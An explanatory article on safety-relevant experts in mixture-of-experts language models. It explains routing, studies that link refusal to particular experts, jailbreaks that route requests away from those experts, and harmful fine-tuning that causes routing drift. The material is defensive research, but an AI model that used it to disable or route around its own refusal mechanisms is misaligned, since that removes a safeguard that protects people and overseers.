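# Safety-relevant experts and routing changes in mixture-of-experts models that keep learning

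## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and what does it mean for one to keep learning?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, that runs only a few of them on each piece of input. A small function, the router, picks which ones run. The design is common in large language models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces it to a 1991 proposal by Jacobs and colleagues, whose network usually ran every expert on every input and used a gate to weight the results, so each added expert made it slower. Shazeer and colleagues later ran only the few highest-scoring experts for each input, which let engineers add experts while keeping the computation per input roughly constant.

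According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses 5.1 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 98 percent of the parameters are in the mixture-of-experts blocks, so most of the model goes unused for any given token.

### One layer, step by step

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and each layer updates the hidden state in two stages. Attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with a set of feed-forward networks and a router. Designers usually leave attention unchanged, partly because the feed-forward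 part accounts for a large share of the computation (Mu and Lin, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*).

The clearest statement of the arithmetic comes from Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*. The hidden state *u* leaves attention and enters the layer. The router holds one vector *e* for each expert, and it multiplies that vector with *u* to give the expert a score *s*. A function called softmax turns the scores into routing weights: it raises the constant 2.718... to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The top-k rule keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. Each surviving expert *E* processes *u*, the layer multiplies its output by its routing weight, and the sum of these products goes on top of *u*:

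$$h = u + \sum_{i \in T(u)} p_i\,E_i(u), \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in T(u)} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_i = e_i \cdot u$$

Here *T(u)* is the set of *k* selected experts and *h* is the hidden state that the next layer receives. In this version, as in gpt-oss, the weights of the selected experts add up to 1. Dai and colleagues instead apply softmax over all the experts first and leave the selected experts' weights as they are, so those weights add up to less than 1. Mu and Lin list models of both kinds.

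Every layer has its own router and experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized Qwen3 model, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts in all. A single token passes through 384 of them.

Recent work gives little support to the idea that each expert specialises in a subject such as chemistry or French. *RouterInterp* (2026) favours the view that each expert serves a collection of narrow features from unrelated domains, rather than a single coherent domain. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) adds that we shouldn't expect distances between hidden states or router scores to match human ideas of similarity unless training includes an explicit objective for it. An expert that is often active on harmful requests is therefore probably active on other kinds of input too.

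### A layer with four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and runs two of them per token. For the last token of a harmful request, the router gives the experts scores of 2.0, 1.6, 1.4 and 0.2.

| Expert | Score | Routing weight over all four | Runs? | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.42 | yes | 0.60 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.28 | yes | 0.40 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.23 | no | – |
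| D | 0.2 | 0.07 | no | – |

The exponentials of the four scores are 7.39, 4.95, 4.06 and 1.22, which add up to 17.62. A's routing weight is 7.39 divided by 17.62, or 0.42. Only A and B run, so A's weight in the final output is 7.39 divided by the sum of their two exponentials, 12.34, which gives 0.60.

Suppose expert A is responsible for refusal. Its output pushes the hidden state towards an answer such as "I can't help with that", and the outputs of the other three experts do not. This example is simpler than real models, where researchers report that some experts are often active on harmful requests and that disabling them lowers the refusal rate, but disagree about how much of refusal depends on these experts.

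Each expert's score is the dot product of its router vector and the hidden state, so further training can push A out of the top two without changing the router. If earlier parts of the model change, the hidden state that reaches this layer shifts by some amount *d*, and A's lead over C changes by (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>C</sub>) · *d*. A leads B by 0.4 and C by 0.6. If the shift erases both leads, B and C run and A does not, even though A's weights and the router's vectors are unchanged. After a smaller shift, A may stay in the top two with a lower weight, or keep its weight but produce a different output because its input has changed. Routing drift is a change in the routing weights for the same request after further training.

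### Shared experts and other differences between models

Dai and colleagues noticed that tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so several experts learn it separately. To reduce this duplication, they introduced a few shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's choices. The formula adds the shared experts' outputs without routing weights. If a shared expert produced the refusal in the four-expert layer, no routing change could skip that expert, though a changed hidden state could still alter its output.

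Designs differ widely in how many experts they have and how many run for each token. Qwen3 has no shared experts, unlike the previous generation (Qwen, 2025). Llama 4 Scout has one shared expert and picks one routed expert per token, according to PyTorch, the open-source machine learning project. Kimi K3, the largest model in the table below, runs 16 of its 896 routed experts plus two shared ones, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on making the model run faster. The Gemma 4 figures come from *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026), and those for the remaining models come from *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025).

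| Model | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts that run per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 4 Scout both run one in sixteen of their routed experts, but that means eight experts at a time in Qwen3 and only one in Scout. If one selected expert drops out in Qwen3, the other seven still run. In Scout, choosing a different expert replaces the whole routed part of the layer, and only the shared expert stays. Models with many small experts also have far more ways to combine them. Dai and colleagues calculate that choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing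 8 of 64 allows about 4.4 billion.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek (2024) replaced softmax in its V3 model with the sigmoid function, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, and then divided the selected values by their sum. In the four-expert layer this would give A a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.60. Without load balancing, a router may send almost every token to a few experts while the others learn nothing, so V3 adds a small bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the bias goes down for experts that received too many tokens and up for those that received too few. The bias affects which experts run but not how much weight each one gets. Kimi K3 selects its experts in the same way.

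In the example, the sigmoid values of A and C are 0.88 and 0.80, so a bias of −0.08 on A would be enough for the router to select C instead. If developers leave this mechanism on during later training, heavy traffic to A could cause A to lose its place even if the hidden state and the router's vectors don't change.

### Refusal, fine-tuning and forgetting

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of it. It mostly learns to refuse harmful requests in a later stage called safety training, when developers train it on how to respond to them. At this stage, OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. Safety training changes the model's weights, and more training can change them again in ways that weaken refusal.

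Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, typically to make it good at one job. Companies sell it as a service, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. In harmful fine-tuning, the data includes some harmful examples. Kim and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write that a small portion of such examples can severely damage a model's safety, and that fine-tuning on harmless data alone sometimes does so too. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that it could not then revoke access.

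Training all the weights of a large model is expensive, so most users choose a cheaper method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* sets how thin the two matrices are, and α scales the change. A matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 has four million entries, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 32,000 numbers for it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the user also chooses whether to add these matrices to attention, the experts, the router or some combination. For most of their experiments, Kim and colleagues added them only to attention. In Qwen3-30B-A3B that came to 3.3 million trainable numbers, about 0.01 percent of the model. The weights of every expert and router stayed as they were after safety training, but the hidden states reaching the routers changed.

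Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Li and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning three mixture-of-experts models on mathematics or on classifying what a user wants, then retesting them on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam across many subjects, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Applying LoRA only to attention, which leaves experts and routers unchanged, lowered scores by an average of 10.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 7.9 on IFEval. Training a branch that runs alongside the experts, with about the same number of trainable weights, lowered them by 3.3 and 3.6 points and gave better results on the new tasks.

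A sharper case in the same study is MoE²-LoRA, which adds a pool of small trained modules next to the experts and freezes all the original weights. After the classification training with this method, Qwen3's IFEval score fell from about 34 to 18 percent. The score stayed slightly above its starting point when Li and colleagues moved the additions inside the experts' own weight matrices. Neither result is about refusal, and neither shows whether routing was the cause, since a new module's output can also outweigh an old one's. The drop does show that a model can lose much of an ability even when its original weights are unchanged.

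Continual learning means training a model on one task or body of data after another while trying to preserve what it learned before. In the usual setting, as Mu and Lin describe it, the model no longer has access to the earlier data, and networks trained this way easily lose what they learned from it, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixture-of-experts models look well suited to continual learning because different inputs can use different experts, so new material need not overwrite old. Mu and Lin trace the first use of this idea to CN-DPM, in which each expert handles a subset of the data and the number of experts grows as new data arrives. Adding experts to a trained model is called expert expansion. A developer can also retrain some of the existing experts, or adjust the router so that it uses them differently.

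Freezing old experts protects their weights but doesn't guarantee that the model will keep using them. New experts may compete with the old ones for the same *k* places, and the hidden states that determine which experts are chosen change as the rest of the model learns. Li's survey lists router stability during later training among the field's open questions. This matters for safety when a model learned to refuse before that later training, because the experts trained to refuse might stay intact but go unused.

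## Which experts carry refusal, and how firmly is this known?

Unless a model has experts that carry refusal, further training can't leave them intact but unused. The main evidence that such experts exist comes from *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which switched off 2 to 12 selected experts in each of four open-weight models. The models' refusal rates fell by about 20 percentage points.

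### How SAFEx finds its experts

SAFEx is a procedure that looks for refusing experts by counting how often each expert runs. It needs three sets of requests. The plain set holds harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and illegal activity, which Lai and colleagues sampled from public benchmarks. The disguised set holds the same requests after a jailbreak technique, such as paraphrasing or a change of context, has reworked them. The benign set holds harmless requests. SAFEx records the router's choices while the model responds to each set, then works out the share of tokens on which each expert runs:

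$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathbb{1}[\text{expert } e \text{ runs at token } t \text{ of response } i]}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Here *X* is a set of requests, *T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens in the response to request *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In a layer that runs 8 of its 128 experts per token, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average expert has a value of 0.0625. SAFEx looks for experts with values far above this average.

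A single count depends on which requests happen to be in the set. A few odd ones could push an expert up the ranking. Lai and colleagues therefore add a stability step, which they adapted from a statistical method for choosing variables. They draw several random samples from the same set, rank the experts separately in each sample, and keep only the experts that reach the top *N* every time:

$$E_{\text{top}}(X) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N\big(p(e \mid X^{(k)})\big)$$

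where *X*<sup>(k)</sup> is the *k*-th sample. They then compare the lists for the plain and disguised sets. Experts on both lists are the detecting experts, because a jailbreak leaves the request harmful and an expert that recognises harm should stay active. Experts on the plain list but not on the disguised one are the refusing experts, because they drop out when the model tends to stop refusing.

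In the four-expert layer from earlier, the router sends a plain harmful request to experts A and B. If it sends the disguised version to B and C, then B is a detecting expert and A is a refusing one.

These definitions leave a lot of room for other explanations. They don't use the benign set, so an expert that is active on almost every input would count as a detecting expert. An expert that is active on any plainly worded request, harmful or not, would count as a refusing expert if the unusual wording of jailbreaks sends tokens elsewhere. This could well happen, since Lai and colleagues note that activation patterns on benign requests resemble those on plain harmful ones. The count also runs over the response tokens, and a model tends to write a short refusal to a plain harmful request but a full answer to a successful jailbreak, so an expert might be included because it helps write apologies.

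Lai and colleagues ran one check on each group. For the detecting experts they trained linear probes, small classifiers that turn a weighted sum of the numbers in an expert's output into a probability that the request is harmful. They averaged each expert's output over all the tokens of the request, trained the probe on labelled harmful and benign prompts, and tested it on other prompts. For comparison, they also trained probes on five experts chosen at random from nearby positions. The probes on the detecting experts did better in every model, on accuracy and the other standard classifier measures.

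The outputs of the detecting experts separate harmful from benign requests better than those of neighbouring experts do. But a probe can only show that this information is present, and the model may not use it. Harmful and benign test prompts also usually differ in subject, so a probe may be detecting subject rather than harm.

### Switching the experts off

Lai and colleagues tested the refusing experts more directly. They barred the router from choosing these experts, so that others ran instead, and counted refusals of plain harmful requests before and after.

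| Model | Experts disabled | Share of all routed experts | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Refusal rate on disguised requests, no experts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 5 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

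The drops are 22.0, 22.4, 20.8 and 19.6 points. These are large for so few experts, and they are similar across three developers' models, which have quite different layouts. Mistral's Mixtral, for example, has only eight experts per layer and runs two of them.

However, each model kept between 72 and 77 percent of its original refusal rate. If refusal depended only on the disabled experts, the rate should have fallen much closer to zero. Either SAFEx missed most of the experts that matter, the experts that replaced the disabled ones could also produce refusals, or much of the computation behind refusal happens outside the experts.

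The last column gives another reason for doubt. Lai and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed by shifting tokens away from the refusing experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the loss from the disguise was 48.4 points, more than twice the loss from disabling those experts. In Mixtral, the losses were closer, at 23.8 points from the disguise and 19.6 from disabling the experts. Missing experts might therefore account for most of a jailbreak's effect on Mixtral, but less than half of its effect on Qwen3.

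Lai and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are easier to jailbreak than dense ones, which run all of their weights for every token. Their dense comparison for Qwen3, the 32-billion-parameter version, lost only 27.8 points to the same disguises. Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* (roughly, "Routing Is Alignment"), got the opposite result with the same mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fang compared it with the much smaller dense model Qwen3-4B, which has about as many parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B uses per token. Jailbreak templates succeeded 6.9 percent of the time against the mixture-of-experts model and 17.7 percent against the dense one. Which type is easier to jailbreak seems to depend on the choice of dense model and jailbreaks. Neither result is much evidence of how concentrated refusal is.

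### The missing control

Disabling any busy expert disturbs a model, so a convincing test of whether the 12 experts in Qwen3 have a special connection with refusal would also disable 12 other experts and find a much smaller drop. Lai and colleagues compared against random experts in the probe experiment, but their June 2025 text reports no such comparison for the disabling test. The abstract of the final version of *SAFEx*, published at NeurIPS later that year, repeats the 22-point figure and calls safety behaviour "highly concentrated" without mentioning a random control. Their conference slides also show random experts only alongside the probes.

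Random experts would be too weak a control because a randomly chosen expert is idle most of the time, while SAFEx picks experts near the top of the ranking. A fair control would disable 12 experts that run just as often but are not on SAFEx's list.

The closest thing to this in the paper is a run without the stability step. Lai and colleagues selected refusing experts from a single count, got 15 instead of 12, and disabled them. Qwen3's refusal rate fell 7 points, from 93.6 to 86.6 percent. So disabling 15 experts that look relevant doesn't always lower refusal by 20 points or more. But this also means the size of the effect depends heavily on how the experts are selected, and the run can't rule out that the stability step simply finds the busiest experts.

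A small study suggests why the control matters. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared which experts Mixtral's router chose on ten benign and ten harmful prompts. Of the model's 256 experts, 216 ran about equally often on both sets, 22 ran more often on the benign prompts and 18 ran more often on the harmful ones. When Siddiky disabled the five experts that most favoured *benign* prompts, the model refused 14 of 100 harmful requests, down from 24.

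Siddiky found fewer refusals after disabling benign-leaning experts, which is odd if refusal belongs to experts that respond to harm. In that test, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 8 changed the other way, a split at least as uneven as chance would produce about one time in thirteen. Siddiky repeated the test with five benign-leaning experts chosen by a different measure, based on how strongly the router's weights for each expert affect the model's prediction error. Refusals fell from 34 to 22, with 15 answers changing towards compliance and only 3 towards refusal, which is unlikely to be chance. But the two unmodified runs had differed by ten refusals, as much as the first effect, and Siddiky didn't disable random experts for comparison. If the drops are real, disabling experts with no particular preference for harmful requests can also weaken refusal, which makes SAFEx's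 20-point drop less distinctive.

A model whose answers have become incoherent also stops refusing, so the judge in any test that counts refusals needs a separate category for incoherent answers. Otherwise, the refusal rate will fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

The final version of *SAFEx* adds an experiment in which Lai and colleagues retrained experts with LoRA and combined the resulting updates to strengthen the refusing experts. The model became better at refusing disguised requests. This is a useful repair but weak evidence that refusal was located in those experts before the retraining. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which proposes a training method called RASA, includes the control for this kind of experiment. Retraining an equal number of random experts also made the model reliably harmless against the jailbreak it was trained on, but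 it caused more needless refusals and a greater loss of general ability than retraining the targeted experts.

### Does routing follow intent or topic?

SAFEx compares requests that differ both in wording and in whether the model refuses them. In *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to vary one thing at a time. They asked whether a model refuses by sending harmful requests to different experts, or whether the same experts run either way and refusal happens inside them.

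They used two measures. For the overlap, they add up each expert's routing weight over the tokens of a text, list the eight experts with the largest totals in each layer, and count how many experts are on the lists for both texts. They average this count over the layers, so it runs from 0 to 8. The other measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights *p* and *q* by way of their midpoint *m*:

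$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i+q_i)$$

It is 0 when the weights are identical and grows as they become more different, to a maximum of about 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base 2. Zhang and colleagues compute it at every token and layer and average the results.

Their first comparison kept the harmful request fixed. They collected one continuation in which the model refuses and one in which it complies, fed each through the model, and recorded the routing on the continuation's tokens. As a control, they compared refusals of two different harmful requests.

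The second comparison uses harmless coding and translation tasks. Zhang and colleagues began each task with a fixed prefix that makes the model answer in the style of a refusal, and compared the routing with and without it. Then they compared the routing for coding and translation when both had the prefix.

The third comparison uses harmful requests rewritten by hand to remove the harmful intent but keep the subject and sentence structure. For example, a request for a plan to break into a government database became a request for a plan to protect one. The baseline is the divergence between randomly paired requests of the same kind.

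| Comparison | Shared experts among the top 8 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing and complying with the same request, gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 0.043 |
| Refusing two different requests, gpt-oss-20b | 5.34 | 0.247 |
| Refusing and complying with the same request, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 0.014 |
| Refusing two different requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.71 | 0.349 |
| Refusing and complying with the same request, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 0.005 |
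| Refusing two different requests, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.79 | 0.031 |
| Coding task with and without the refusal text | 7.04 | 0.010 |
| Translation task with and without the refusal text | 7.68 | 0.035 |
| Coding against translation, both with the refusal text | 2.93 | 0.338 |
| Harmful request and its harmless rewrite | – | 0.101 |
| Two random harmful requests | – | 0.236 |
| Two random harmless requests | – | 0.228 |

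Routing changes only slightly when a model goes from refusal to compliance, and far less than when it goes from coding to translation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that routing depends mostly on the topic, and that refusal may happen inside the experts the router would have selected for that topic anyway.

The case is stronger for some models than for others. In gpt-oss-20b, refusing and complying share almost all of their top eight experts, while changing the request replaces between two and three per layer. The gap is much smaller in Qwen3, where switching from refusal to compliance replaces an average of 0.82 of the top eight experts per layer, almost two thirds of the 1.29 that changing the request replaces.

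Qwen3's divergence figures look far more lopsided, at 0.014 against 0.349, but a small divergence can hide a change in which experts run. If A's score in the earlier four-expert layer drops from 2.0 to 1.3, the routing weights over all four experts go from 0.42, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.07 to 0.26, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.09. The router now runs B and C, and no longer runs A, the refusing expert. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.014 with natural logarithms.

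Only the third comparison bears on intent, and it is the smallest, with seven matched pairs listed by Zhang and colleagues. Some of the pairs change more than the intent. For example, a request for ways to deceive a boss became one for ways to get a good job. Even so, the divergence is a little over two fifths of the random-pair baseline, which is less than a change of topic produces. Seven pairs are too few to tell how much of that divergence comes from the intent and how much from the changed words.

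Fang measured the same quantity in Qwen3-30B-A3B and found an average divergence of 0.194 between harmful and benign inputs across the 48 layers. The router's choices were also less widely spread on harmful prompts, with an entropy of 5.67 bits against 6.08 on benign ones, equivalent to an even spread over about 51 and 68 experts respectively. Despite these differences, Fang could not attribute safety to any identifiable group of "safety experts", whereas Lai and colleagues report finding twelve in the same model.

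"Topic" only loosely describes what the router follows. Code and translation differ in vocabulary and grammar as well as in subject, and Siddiky notes that Mixtral's developers found its routing follows syntax more than subject.

### Do routing counts point to the refusal signal?

SAFEx and similar methods assume that the experts that matter for refusal are the ones that run more on harmful requests. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) tested this assumption on gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and the small open model OLMoE.

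Using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, they first counted how often each expert had the highest score in its layer on the last five tokens of each prompt, then took the difference between the two sets. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts had the highest score about equally often on both sets, but a few had it much more often on one. These few look like the "safety experts" of earlier papers.

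Counting only the top expert exaggerates the contrast. In gpt-oss-20b, the four experts that run for a token have nearly equal weights, with the highest only 1.1 times the fourth, so each supplies about a quarter of the layer's output. Together they hold 15 percent of the routing weight over all 32 experts, compared with 12.5 percent if the weight were spread evenly. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the router's choices were more spread out, with 38 percent higher entropy.

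They then computed each expert's refusal signal, which is its average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones, and scored how strongly that signal affects the model's tendency to refuse. If counts were a good guide, the experts with the largest difference in counts would also have the signals that affect refusal most.

The two measures mostly ranked experts differently. Marbut and colleagues tested three models without a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the user's request), with a short one that tells the model to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer one that gives general safety guidance. Across these nine settings, the rank correlation between the two measures ran from −0.35 to 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. When they searched the experts with the largest differences in counts for the one whose signal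 had the most effect, that expert ranked anywhere from 3rd to 68th by count.

They also compared experts that the counts had flagged with randomly chosen experts from the rest, after applying the same initial screening to both groups. In gpt-oss-20b, the flagged experts' signals had clearly more effect on refusal in all three settings. In Mixtral and OLMoE, they had no significant advantage in any setting, and in Mixtral with either system prompt, the random experts' signals had more effect on average.

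This comparison is also limited because Marbut and colleagues had to run every expert on every token to get a signal for each one, even on tokens for which the router would have skipped it. An expert that the router seldom picks could have a strong refusal signal that almost never reaches the rest of the model. Their results therefore describe what experts could contribute if selected, while the counts show which ones the router selects.

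Marbut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the mismatch may arise because their counts find mainly the detecting experts in SAFEx's sense, while the strongest refusal signals belong to the refusing experts. This is plausible because the counts cover the last tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

Some of the refusal signal in the hidden state that leaves a layer can come from attention and earlier layers rather than from that layer's experts. Marbut and colleagues found that signals from expert outputs had on average 54 to 61 percent as much effect as the signal in the full hidden state at the same layer, and 78 percent when they chose the best layer for the experts separately. The same-layer figure fell from 76 percent without a system prompt to 46 percent with a safety-related one. They suggest, again without a direct test, that the experts hold the refusals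 a model learned in training, while attention carries out those instructed by a system prompt.

If they are right, one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons is somewhat weaker evidence. The text in front of the coding and translation tasks contains a request to refuse, so it may produce refusals largely through attention. It could leave the routing unchanged even in a model with a few experts devoted to learned refusals.

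Zhang et al. and Marbut et al. also weakened refusal by intervening inside the models, which confirms that the parts they studied influence it.

### Can both pictures be right?

The two sides directly disagree only about the strong claim that a model refuses by using experts that it doesn't use when it complies. Even on this claim, the average overlap can't settle the matter for Qwen3. Lai and colleagues' twelve experts are 0.2 percent of the total. Suppose all twelve are among the top eight experts in their layers when the model refuses, drop out when it complies, and nothing else changes. That makes 12 changes over 48 layers, which lowers the average overlap from 8 to 7.75. Zhang and colleagues measured 7.18 in a later release of the same model, equivalent to about 39 changes, which could include all twelve experts.

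In gpt-oss-20b there is much less room for experts that change with refusal. An overlap of 7.92 over 24 layers amounts to about two changes in the whole model. If refusal does change which experts are used, either only a couple of experts change or the changes are too brief to alter the totals for a whole continuation. The strongest evidence against a separate route for refusals therefore comes from a model that Lai and colleagues did not test in SAFEx.

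Zhang and colleagues feed in the same request followed by either a refusal or a harmful answer. Later tokens in a transformer can't affect earlier ones, so the routing on the request is identical in both cases. But the model's first decision about whether to refuse depends on the last token before its answer, so comparing the continuations can't reveal an expert that tips the model towards refusal at that point. The comparison does show that writing a refusal and writing a harmful answer use mostly the same experts.

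It is also possible that the experts which SAFEx finds handle topics, and that refusal is one of the things they do. Suppose expert A in the four-expert layer runs whenever a request is about chemistry, and safety training has taught A to push dangerous chemistry questions towards a refusal. Harmful and harmless chemistry questions would then have nearly the same routing, as Zhang and colleagues found. Disabling A would lower the refusal rate, as Lai and colleagues found, but it would also remove whatever else A does for chemistry. (Chemistry is a simplification, since a real expert probably serves a mixture of narrow features.)

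Disabling a pure refusal expert should reduce refusals on all subjects without worsening answers to harmless questions, whereas disabling a topic expert should reduce refusals only on some subjects and worsen answers to harmless questions on those same subjects. Measuring both refusals and the quality of harmless answers by subject would distinguish these explanations.

Marbut and colleagues' result fits with either explanation and adds a reason why most refusals survived in SAFEx. An expert that runs equally often on harmful and harmless requests can still push harmful ones towards refusal, and counting activations would miss it. If many experts are like that, the experts on SAFEx's list do contribute to refusal, but the list is incomplete, and disabling them should remove only some of the refusals.

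The two explanations imply different risks for a model that keeps learning. If refusal depends largely on a dozen experts, later training could weaken it by routing harmful requests away from them, and a developer could watch for that. If refusal is spread over the experts that handle each topic, any change in which experts handle a topic might weaken refusals on that topic. Routing drift in chemistry, for example, could weaken refusals about chemistry and leave the others alone, and a developer watching only twelve experts would miss it. The evidence favours a mixture of the two, with the balance differing between models. It is too thin to establish the balance in any one model, mostly because none of these researchers has disabled equally busy experts as a control.

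### Two meanings of "safety-critical expert"

Papers in this area often call the experts that they single out "safety-critical", and they don't all mean the same thing.

Lai and colleagues focus mainly on refusal-linked experts, which run often on plain harmful requests and whose loss lowers the refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues focus on a similar group, experts that get more routing weight on harmful instructions than on benign ones, but they select them without testing the effect of disabling them. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* focuses on experts with a disproportionate part in adversarial behaviour. These are jailbreak-activated experts, which run more when a disguised request gets through.

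SAFEx and RASA identify nearly opposite groups of experts. In the four-expert layer, a plain request runs A and B, and a disguised one runs B and C. SAFEx lists A, the refusal-linked expert, because the jailbreak bypasses it, while RASA lists C because the jailbreak activates it.

The same advice about "safety-critical experts" can therefore help in one case but not in the other. Freezing A protects weights that already produce refusals, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak that is routed to C. Retraining C to refuse closes that gap but doesn't keep the router sending plain requests to A. In their work on fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues use the term for refusal-linked experts, so the drift they measure is a loss of routing weight on experts like A.

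## Does fine-tuning steer harmful requests away from the experts that refuse?

OLMoE can lose most of its refusals even when fine-tuning leaves the weights of every expert and router unchanged. In *SafeMoE*, the 2026 conference version of their fine-tuning study, Kim, Song and colleagues trained the model on data in which one example in eleven was harmful. Its harmfulness score, the percentage of answers to harmful test requests that a classifier judges unsafe, rose from 0 to 62. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to routing drift, arguing that the experts linked to refusal are intact but the routers now send harmful requests to other experts.

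### What they trained

Kim and colleagues imitated an attack on a company that sells fine-tuning, in which a customer hides harmful examples in the training data for an ordinary task. For OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 7 to 16 billion parameters, they mixed 500 harmful examples with 5,000 from a task such as summarising chat conversations or writing database queries. In other runs they used only harmless data. They tested a harsher attack on the larger models, from gpt-oss-20b up to a Mixtral with 141 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on 500 harmful examples alone.

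In most of these runs LoRA changed only attention, as in the Qwen3 figures given earlier. In OLMoE it changed only attention's query and value matrices, which determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens and what it takes. Across the study's eight models, between 0.011 and 0.023 percent of the parameters were trainable.

The altered hidden state can change both which experts the router chooses and what the experts that still run output. Attention also adds its output to the hidden state without passing through any expert. A new harmful answer could come through any of these paths, and Kim and colleagues claim that the change of experts matters most.

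They also ran the attack on OLMoE with all weights trainable, and harmfulness reached 58, slightly below the 62 from training attention alone. Freezing the experts and routers therefore did not protect refusal in this test, which is a bad sign for continual learning methods that freeze old experts to preserve what they do.

### How they measure drift

For each harmful request, Kim and colleagues look at the last token, where the model is about to begin its answer. This is the point that a comparison of finished refusals and finished harmful answers can't cover. At each layer they apply softmax to the router's scores, once in the safety-trained model and once in the fine-tuned one. If *p* stands for the original routing weights and *q* for the new ones, the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p* to *q*:

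$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical, and it grows most when an expert with a large weight loses nearly all of it. The sum includes every expert in the layer, even those the top-k rule leaves out.

In the four-expert layer from earlier, the router dropped A, the refusing expert, and ran B and C when A's score fell from 2.0 to 1.3. If fine-tuning instead raises A's score from 2.0 to 3.5, A still runs, its weight after rescaling rises from 0.60 to 0.87, and the push towards refusal gets stronger.

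| A's score | Routing weights of A, B, C and D | Experts that run | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (original) | 0.42, 0.28, 0.23, 0.07 | A and B | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.26, 0.36, 0.29, 0.09 | B and C | 0.056 |
| 3.5 | 0.76, 0.11, 0.09, 0.03 | A and B | 0.27 |

The change that makes the layer stop refusing produces about a fifth as much drift as the one that strengthens refusal. The formula doesn't include the cut-off between the experts that run and those that don't, so a modest fall in score that crosses the cut-off counts for less than a big rise that doesn't. A rise in drift also shows only that the routing of harmful requests has changed, not whether it moved towards or away from the refusing experts.

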